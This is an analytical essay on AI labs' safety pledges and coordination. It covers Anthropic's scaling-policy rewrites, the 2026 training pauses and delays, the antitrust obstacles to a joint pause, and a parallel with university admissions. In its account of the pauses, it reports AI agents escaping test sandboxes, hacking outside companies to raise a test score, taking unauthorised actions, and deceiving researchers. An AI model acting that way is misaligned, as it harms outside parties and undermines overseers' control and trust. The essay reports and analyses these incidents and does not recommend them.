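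But the companies were also responding to the same outside pressure. The British government was asking for policies of this kind before its AI summit in November 2023, and Anthropic said this had motivated it to publish. METR was already consulting several parties about such policies, and expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong one within months. Google DeepMind's framework appeared just before the Seoul summit. So most of these companies would probably have published something by mid-2024 even without Anthropic, whose contribution was to make it happen sooner and to influence the policies' form, in which a given ability triggers a given safeguard.

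The case that Anthropic influenced the laws is stronger. Karnofsky observed that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, and that it is much easier to require what developers already do. Anthropic had shown that a company could publish a framework and still compete, but because it never paused, it could not show that a company could pause and still compete.

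Anthropic came closest to pausing in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models would not help people build chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready, so the company activated them and carried on. That month it also changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of it made little difference to the risk. Anthropic had already admitted to some small lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. The policy had taken money and effort, but Anthropic had not yet lost any ground to its rivals because of it.

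### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by describing a collective action problem, in which the total risk from AI depends on all developers. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and to influence events. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

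The argument holds only if the careful company does more good at the frontier than harm by making the race closer. Any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the argument, and that is easy for a company to believe. Still, the argument exposes a real weakness in the 2023 pledge, which would have required Anthropic to stop even if stopping did not change the total risk.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI systems can do the work of a large team of top researchers be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not use a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself promises only to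 run ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of its AI development and examine them for signs of trouble, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the results. It intends to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever others do.

Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are risky too, it must explain the comparison in the report and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

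This keeps a little of METR's escape clause, since Anthropic still has to admit the danger. But it allows the comparison with other companies' models that Anthropic had ruled out in the 2023 footnote. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it only if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

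### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

The remaining conditional commitments are in Appendix A, which covers three situations. Two involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Trigger | Promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
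| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction | Yes, until Anthropic has matched it |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

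Anthropic does not promise to delay if at least one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation most people have in mind when they talk about a race. It promises to delay when it has a clear lead, but a leader loses fairly little by waiting, as with Mythos. Its promise to match careful competitors is like that of a player in a stag hunt who will show restraint if everyone else does.

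That promise requires strong evidence about every such competitor, so one careless company is enough to cancel it. If every lab adopted Appendix A, they could all keep racing while each waited for proof about the others. Karnofsky concedes most of this. He describes these commitments as a way to signal intentions rather than a serious solution to a coordination problem, and says their upsides and downsides are both pretty low. They could still do some good if a lab found a convincing way to show that its models were safe and shared the evidence, since the other labs would then have a standard to match.

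Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. The three promises have not changed. Since version 3.1, published in April after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic has said it remains free to pause in other situations, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. A rival could not base its plans on that statement, because it expresses only an attitude.

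The promises of delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has changed. A model now counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count as an acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. So AI could do much of a lab's research without triggering either promise of delay.

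Other revisions changed who can check Anthropic's work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as version 3.0 promised.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky gives the fullest account of how the old policy worked from the inside, and some of it is unflattering to the company. He is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025. In his view, the policy was supposed to get safeguards built, give lawmakers a model to copy and create agreement about risks. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

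Karnofsky credits the old RSP with one clear achievement, making Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized the filters against these jailbreaks largely because the RSP required them, and the rest of the company then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the products, sales staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky doubts that this would have happened without a published goal that made it embarrassing to fall short, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

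Karnofsky says that ASL-3 gave staff a sense of urgency, but the higher levels had the opposite effect. People at Anthropic understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought that models might need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it was effectively a pause. RAND says that its highest security level is currently impossible. So staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope that the threshold was still far off.

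He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds, because a positive finding could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but there is some evidence that they had become hard to make. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The rule had made honest measurement harder, which is a serious defect in a policy that relies on measurement.

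Karnofsky's argument about the "grey zone" bears most directly on moving first. This is the period, which may last years, between when a company can no longer show that its model is safe and when it can show others that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. The old policy would have forced a pause near the beginning of the grey zone. Karnofsky expects that rivals and politicians would then have seen Anthropic as raising a false alarm, and that the pause would have helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He thinks METR's escape clause has the same problem, because it depends on a company knowing when the danger has become immediate and being able to convince others of it.

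This is a good reason not to tie a pause to one test result, but it doesn't show that pausing is useless. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has a private list of them, but he doesn't trust anyone to write them down in advance as a rule. Rivals can't see the list, so it can't influence them.

He also claims that today's environment does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by the leader "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But in the payoff table used earlier, B gains most by competing while A restrains, so that response fits a prisoner's dilemma. His claim makes more sense alongside his remark that he does not see the race as a coordination problem.

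Suppose B thinks the danger is exaggerated or expects to win, and so values a race between both firms at 3.5 instead of 1. B would then prefer racing against A to having both stop, which is worth only 3. A's threat to resume racing would no longer deter B, so repeated play and conditional promises wouldn't help. The industry also wouldn't be in a bad equilibrium as defined here, because B prefers the race. Only a change in B's payoffs, for example through a law, could make B stop.

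The main question is whether such companies exist, and Karnofsky chose not to name any. His view is also in tension with version 3.0, in which Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem. Altman's later support for a joint slowdown suggests that at least one major rival would prefer mutual restraint, though he risked little by saying so.

### The charge of broken promises

Karnofsky admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he points out that the company could always revise the policy. Critics reply that Anthropic's staff said something quite different at the time.

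In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast. They had contrasted it with the vague assurances about not pushing the frontier, and had told him to hold Anthropic to the RSP. He quoted an online exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the idea in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only meant that it drew clear lines, and had never claimed Anthropic would not move them.

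Hubinger's defence may be fair to his literal words. But readers had reason to believe Anthropic had promised to pause, because its own statement about the British government's proposals had singled out the pause as the notable part. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that the company and much of its staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

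Habryka does not think Anthropic should have kept the policy. He considers the old RSP unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should never have published it. For years he had told employees that they could not achieve security against state-backed hackers, and they had dismissed him. He even questions Karnofsky's success story, since he believes that about ten hours of effort will still jailbreak any model, a small obstacle for someone building a biological weapon. (He adds that he has spent only about five hours on the question and may be wrong.)

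The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break its word in an actual case, but he objects to how far the change goes. Version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a careless rival had already crossed a threshold or was about to, while version 3 lets Anthropic cross first. He also objects when Karnofsky cites the angry reaction as a reason to make fewer commitments. People's anger at a broken promise was the only thing enforcing the commitments, so a company that treats the anger as the problem gives up what would make its next promise believable.

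Anthropic could lose its influence as a first mover because of this. The stag hunt used earlier requires rivals to be at least two-thirds sure that Anthropic will stick to a decision, and few would now be that sure, whatever they thought of its reasons. On the other hand, an openly conditional promise can influence rivals in a way that a supposedly unconditional one can't. Mowshowitz notes that rivals would have had more reason to hold back if Anthropic had said from the start that it would do so only if they did too.

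A more damaging possibility is that the pledge delayed regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim was to make strict rules more likely by showing that they worked in practice. According to Thomas, this failed partly because politics changed and partly because precise thresholds proved so hard to set. Neither could point to a law that passed or failed because of the policy.

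Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but ended up mildly in favour. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and really pause, which they had always considered unlikely. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, but it would be constantly tempted to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, which they preferred. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a Risk Report reaching the same conclusion would not get the same reaction.

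They have substantial reservations. They object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they think it should push harder for regulation if it really believes it faces a collective action problem. They also warn that companies that modelled their policies on the RSP may now weaken those policies without publishing anything in return, much as the central player in Skyrms's model can lead a whole group back to hunting hare.

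There is already some evidence that the softer approach can get work done. In October 2026, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of having an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matches or beats all the participants in its public reward programme, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But that goal never conflicted with training the next model. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company. In November 2026, the month of its training delay, Anthropic activated part of the RSP, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

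## Calls and delays to slow frontier AI in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would only let less careful ones set the pace. In the months that followed, people at several leading labs called for a joint slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their training for weeks. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed a training run alone, and it said nothing had gone wrong to force the decision.

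### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help). According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

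*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. A credible pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of this existed in June, so the promise did not yet require Anthropic to do anything. An account of the essay from Fudan University in China highlighted the same condition, that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a joint one.

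The next call came in July, when 1,171 employees of the labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the signatories' employers, but not xAI.

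Signing the statement committed nobody to slow down, but it may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. In a stag hunt, a lab that would prefer joint restraint but doubts its rivals has some reason to doubt them less after seeing their chief scientists' names on the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, was less hopeful about what labs would do in the meantime: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

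In September the heads of the two companies both discussed slowing AI development. Altman told staff at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 11 September by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

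Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to get a better score on a test. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

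Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first. He wrote that the second would need government support because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Heads of rival labs endorsed the essay the same day, but a company risks little by praising a plan that depends mostly on governments and other companies.

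The evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

### Pauses after incidents and failed tests

OpenAI was the first to pause, stopping some of its training for two weeks. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

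On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the live internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause as long as people followed its guardrails.

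Both companies used the time to add controls. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

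Despite the new controls, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed in late October after overhauling its security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted at least three weeks and perhaps as many as seven.

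At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). OpenAI had planned the model as a big improvement in handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a month or two longer for an improved model.

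There is no public sign that Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab paused training in these months.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, for its next frontier Claude model. Pre-training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of Anthropic's model weights. He said that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not responding to any incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

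Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to other projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It kept selling its current models. But it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

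A third measure is meant to continue beyond January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the rule is experimental and that Amodei sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

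Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. This can be reconciled with the June essay. A six-week delay is probably too short to change which company leads, so Anthropic's argument against stopping alone hardly applies to it. Such a short delay also does little to slow the field unless others join.

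OpenAI responded later the same day with an essay of its own, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in safety methods, and at each one developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going on. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it left open where the threshold should lie and how a lab would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, to give labs a common measure of progress.

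OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have done so in the first days of December, and the visible reaction in China was news coverage. It is early to judge, since a rival would have until January to match Anthropic.

### What the delays cost

METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If a six-week delay in training sets a lab back by a full six weeks, the longest tasks its best model can complete at any given date are about a fifth shorter than they would have been. On the same assumption, OpenAI's two-week pause shortens them by about 8 per cent.

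These figures are probably too high. During a delay, researchers can keep designing the next model, and the company can keep selling its current ones or use idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic may lose more from transferring over 100 people, who would otherwise have been improving its models, than from the delay itself. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but neither has quantified it.

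Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors seem not to have minded. One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders were also reacting to whatever else they learned that day. But if investors do reward restraint, the rise in share price immediately made up for part of what Anthropic lost by giving up its lead. The delay would then be a weaker signal of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, but rivals would have a better reason to copy it. A company that expects its shares to rise when it delays a risky model can do so without trusting its rivals to delay theirs.

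### Whether one delay led to another

Anthropic's summer pause probably began before OpenAI published its long explanation, since it had already lasted several weeks when Anthropic disclosed it 13 days after that explanation. Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with, so the pause itself may not have been imitation. But Anthropic may have followed OpenAI in disclosing it, because the first lab to admit that it has stopped training risks looking uniquely careless, a risk the second lab doesn't face.

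Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with the two pauses. An online commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. In the same post, he hoped that next time the labs would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events", acknowledging that the incidents came before the pauses. Shared alarm could have prompted both the statement and the pauses, without either causing the other.

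OpenAI's later actions also had internal causes, a security failure in one case and bad test results in the other. Outside influence may still have played a part. A company can find that a model is deceptive and release it anyway. OpenAI may have been less willing to do that in late September, after its chief executive had talked about a pause and Amodei had urged every lab to act as if the July breach had happened to it. To judge whether OpenAI was less willing, an outsider would need to know how it treated similar test results in the spring.

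Employees of Google and Meta signed the same statement, and their companies faced the same public alarm, yet neither company is known to have paused. This suggests that serious incidents did more than calls for restraint to bring about the pauses at other labs. (Amodei says that similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, so the difference may be one of degree.) But plans to go public could also explain why some labs paused and others didn't. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, at valuations of around a trillion dollars, while Google and Meta had been listed for years.

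Government pressure is harder to assess because it affected everyone. When OpenAI explained its pause in August, Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate (TechSpot, *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*, 2026). Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The Democrats had won back Congress by the time Anthropic announced its delay, and *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, treats their win as background to the decision. A lab that expects regulation has reason to act early, both to look responsible and to show lawmakers what kind of rule it could accept.

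Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five not prompted by an incident or a failed test, so it is the best candidate for a first move made at a sacrifice. It does not look like a response to a rival's restraint, because OpenAI had resumed training about a month earlier, and a company that holds back only when others do would have taken that as a reason to go ahead.

### Whether slowing down suits the labs

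Some critics suspect a strategic retreat, in which a lab slows down for its own reasons and presents this as concern for the public. Siddiqui reported some evidence for this. In the same week that Altman raised a voluntary pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, because Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had to protect capacity for existing customers. A company short of computing power gives up less by training less, since it can use the chips elsewhere. But the shortage doesn't explain the August pause very well, because there was a real safety problem even if slowing down was also convenient. OpenAI had brought in outside groups to study the breach, and one of them, Redwood Research, described the agents' behaviour as misaligned score-seeking.

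Nolan wrote that over the summer the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that customers left. Her account raises the question of whether the stock market influenced them. The dates count against the simplest suspicion about the November delay, that it was meant to raise the price of Anthropic's share sale. The shares began trading on 19 November, after the sale had raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The announcement of the delay came on 30 November, too late to affect the sale price, though it could still benefit everyone who held the shares.

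A joint slowdown could suit the labs even better than slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To a critic, this sounds like an agreement among today's leading labs to keep their lead and spend less on competing with each other. Amodei has written that Anthropic faces similar accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its warnings and its advocacy of regulation.

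Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choices forced by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. The details of Amodei's proposals for legislation help his case, because a company that was mainly trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield AI companies from lawsuits.

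The safety community makes almost the opposite complaint, that the delay is too small. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its pursuit of the lead pushes other companies to race.

Motives matter less for predicting whether rivals will follow than for judging Anthropic's character. Rivals can learn little from a convenient delay about what the company will do when delaying is inconvenient. But if a scandal reliably makes it profitable for any lab to slow down, each lab can predict, without thinking well of the others, that they will slow down after scandals of their own.

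### What would let rivals rely on a delay

A rival can respond in time to a delay only if it learns of the delay early, can verify it, and knows what would end it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, made a similar point when he called the summer pauses a good first step but said he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

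| Delay | When others learned of it | Outside checks | What ended or will end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer, two weeks | After the breach that caused it | Outside groups studied the breach | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Afterwards | METR agreed to review the incidents | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September to October | After the incident that caused it | None known | A security overhaul |
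| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | When OpenAI dropped the launch | None known | Cancelled; a later version replaced it |
| Anthropic, November to January | Partway through | Evaluators already working inside the company | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |

By reviewing an incident, METR could establish what Claude had done in a test, but that would not show whether Anthropic had really stopped training, or for how long. The embedded evaluators are more promising for checking a pause. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their tasks include checking that a company keeps its safety commitments and examining how it trains its models, so they could presumably see whether a large training run had started, but rivals would benefit only if the evaluators were free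 to tell them.

Anthropic's latest delay also comes closest to having advance notice and an end date, but it falls short on both. When Amodei published his essay, the original start date had arrived or was close, which left other labs about a month to react. He also said that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). By the standard of Anthropic's own June essay, the November delay has no stated trigger, and Anthropic decides when to lift it.

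The decision also does not depend on what rivals do. Amodei did not offer to wait longer if OpenAI or Google postponed a run of its own, so a lab that followed Anthropic's example could not expect more restraint from Anthropic in return. In a stag hunt, this may not matter if rivals believe Anthropic will keep restraining itself, but the history of its pledge to pause gives them some reason to wait and see. The 14-day rule could do more for Anthropic's reputation than the longer delay, because it applies to every frontier model and an evaluator could check it each time.

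### The antitrust obstacle to a joint pause

Labs that want to go beyond separate delays and agree on a pause face an obstacle in American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead points out that a joint pause would take the same form, since rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

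Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering worse and more dangerous. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any court reaches that conclusion, and the triple damages the company would owe if it lost.

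How much risk the labs run depends on the design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and pauses work on any model that fails. Other developers then hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

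- If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure but without an agreement, the legal risk is low.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. One lab's failed test would still reduce its competitors' output.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

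The measures that make a pause work better also make it look more like a cartel. Commitments, duties to notify the others, verification and penalties for cheating all make it easier for a lab to trust its rivals, but they are also evidence of an agreement. The law therefore favours the kind of restraint that Anthropic considered nearly useless in June, one without these measures. This makes costly first moves especially important, because a lab that delays on its own and a rival that independently chooses to do the same have not made an agreement. A conditional promise is legally more awkward, because the more clearly a company states what it will do if the others reciprocate, the more their reciprocation looks like acceptance of an offer.

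One remedy is guidance from the agencies that enforce antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. That would reassure the labs somewhat, but a federal decision not to sue does not bind state attorneys general. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could become a cover for ordinary collusion.

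The cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models cross specified thresholds. Companies would not be conspiring with their competitors by obeying it, and with a large enough penalty, they would not need to trust one another either. Amodei's November proposals include a rule that a developer whose model passed a set level of ability could not keep training it or release it until safety and security had improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised for itself in 2023.

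In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass anything like this. On 30 November, Lotz wrote that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

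## Universities that moved first on early admission and on rankings

Anthropic's delay is too recent to judge, but two similar attempts by American universities are old enough to assess. In 2006 Harvard, Princeton and the University of Virginia stopped admitting students early and hoped others would do the same. Hardly any did, and all three had reversed the decision by early 2011. In November 2022 Yale Law School stopped supplying data for the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, and less than three months later 42 law schools were boycotting them.

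### How early admission works

American students usually apply to several colleges by about 1 January, hear back around 1 April and choose by 1 May. Most selective colleges also have an early round, with applications due around 1 November and answers in December. In a binding round, called early decision, students promise to attend if admitted. In a non-binding round, called early action, they can wait until May to choose. Princeton and the University of Virginia had binding early rounds. Harvard's was non-binding, but its applicants could not apply early anywhere else.

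Applying early improved a student's chances of admission about as much as 100 extra points on the SAT, the main admissions test, according to a passage from *The Early Admissions Game*, by Christopher Avery, Andrew Fairbanks and Richard Zeckhauser, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Entering the Elite* (2003). *Early Admissions at Selective Colleges* (Avery and Levin, 2009) compared applicants with similar test scores, schools and accomplishments, using a survey of 3,294 strong students from 396 high schools. Applying early raised their chance of admission by 17 to 20 percentage points in non-binding rounds and by 31 to 37 points in binding ones.

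Admissions officers often reply that early applicants are better in ways such data don't show. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Applying early decision helped an applicant's chances four times as much as going from ordinary club activities to something like a state championship.

Colleges have two reasons to reward early applicants. First, applying early shows real interest, and students admitted early are more likely to enrol, even when the offer isn't binding. Second, an early round helps a college win students from its competitors. A strong student who prefers Harvard but isn't sure of getting in may commit herself in November to a lower-ranked college, where applying early gives her a much better chance. That college has then secured someone Harvard might have admitted in April. A college that drops its early round while others keep theirs loses its best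 measure of enthusiasm and leaves such students to its rivals.

In Avery and Levin's model, a top college may prefer that everyone end early admission, but a lower-ranked one is better off with binding early admission than with none. Unless the lower-ranked college cares a good deal about fairness, it isn't in a bad equilibrium and has no reason to follow a college that ends early admission. In a version of the model where some students cannot apply early, even non-binding early admission can leave every college worse off. Colleges then admit some weaker students because they applied early and reject stronger ones who couldn't, but a college that stopped alone would do worse still, because its rivals would keep using early applications to identify enthusiastic students.

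### Three universities drop it

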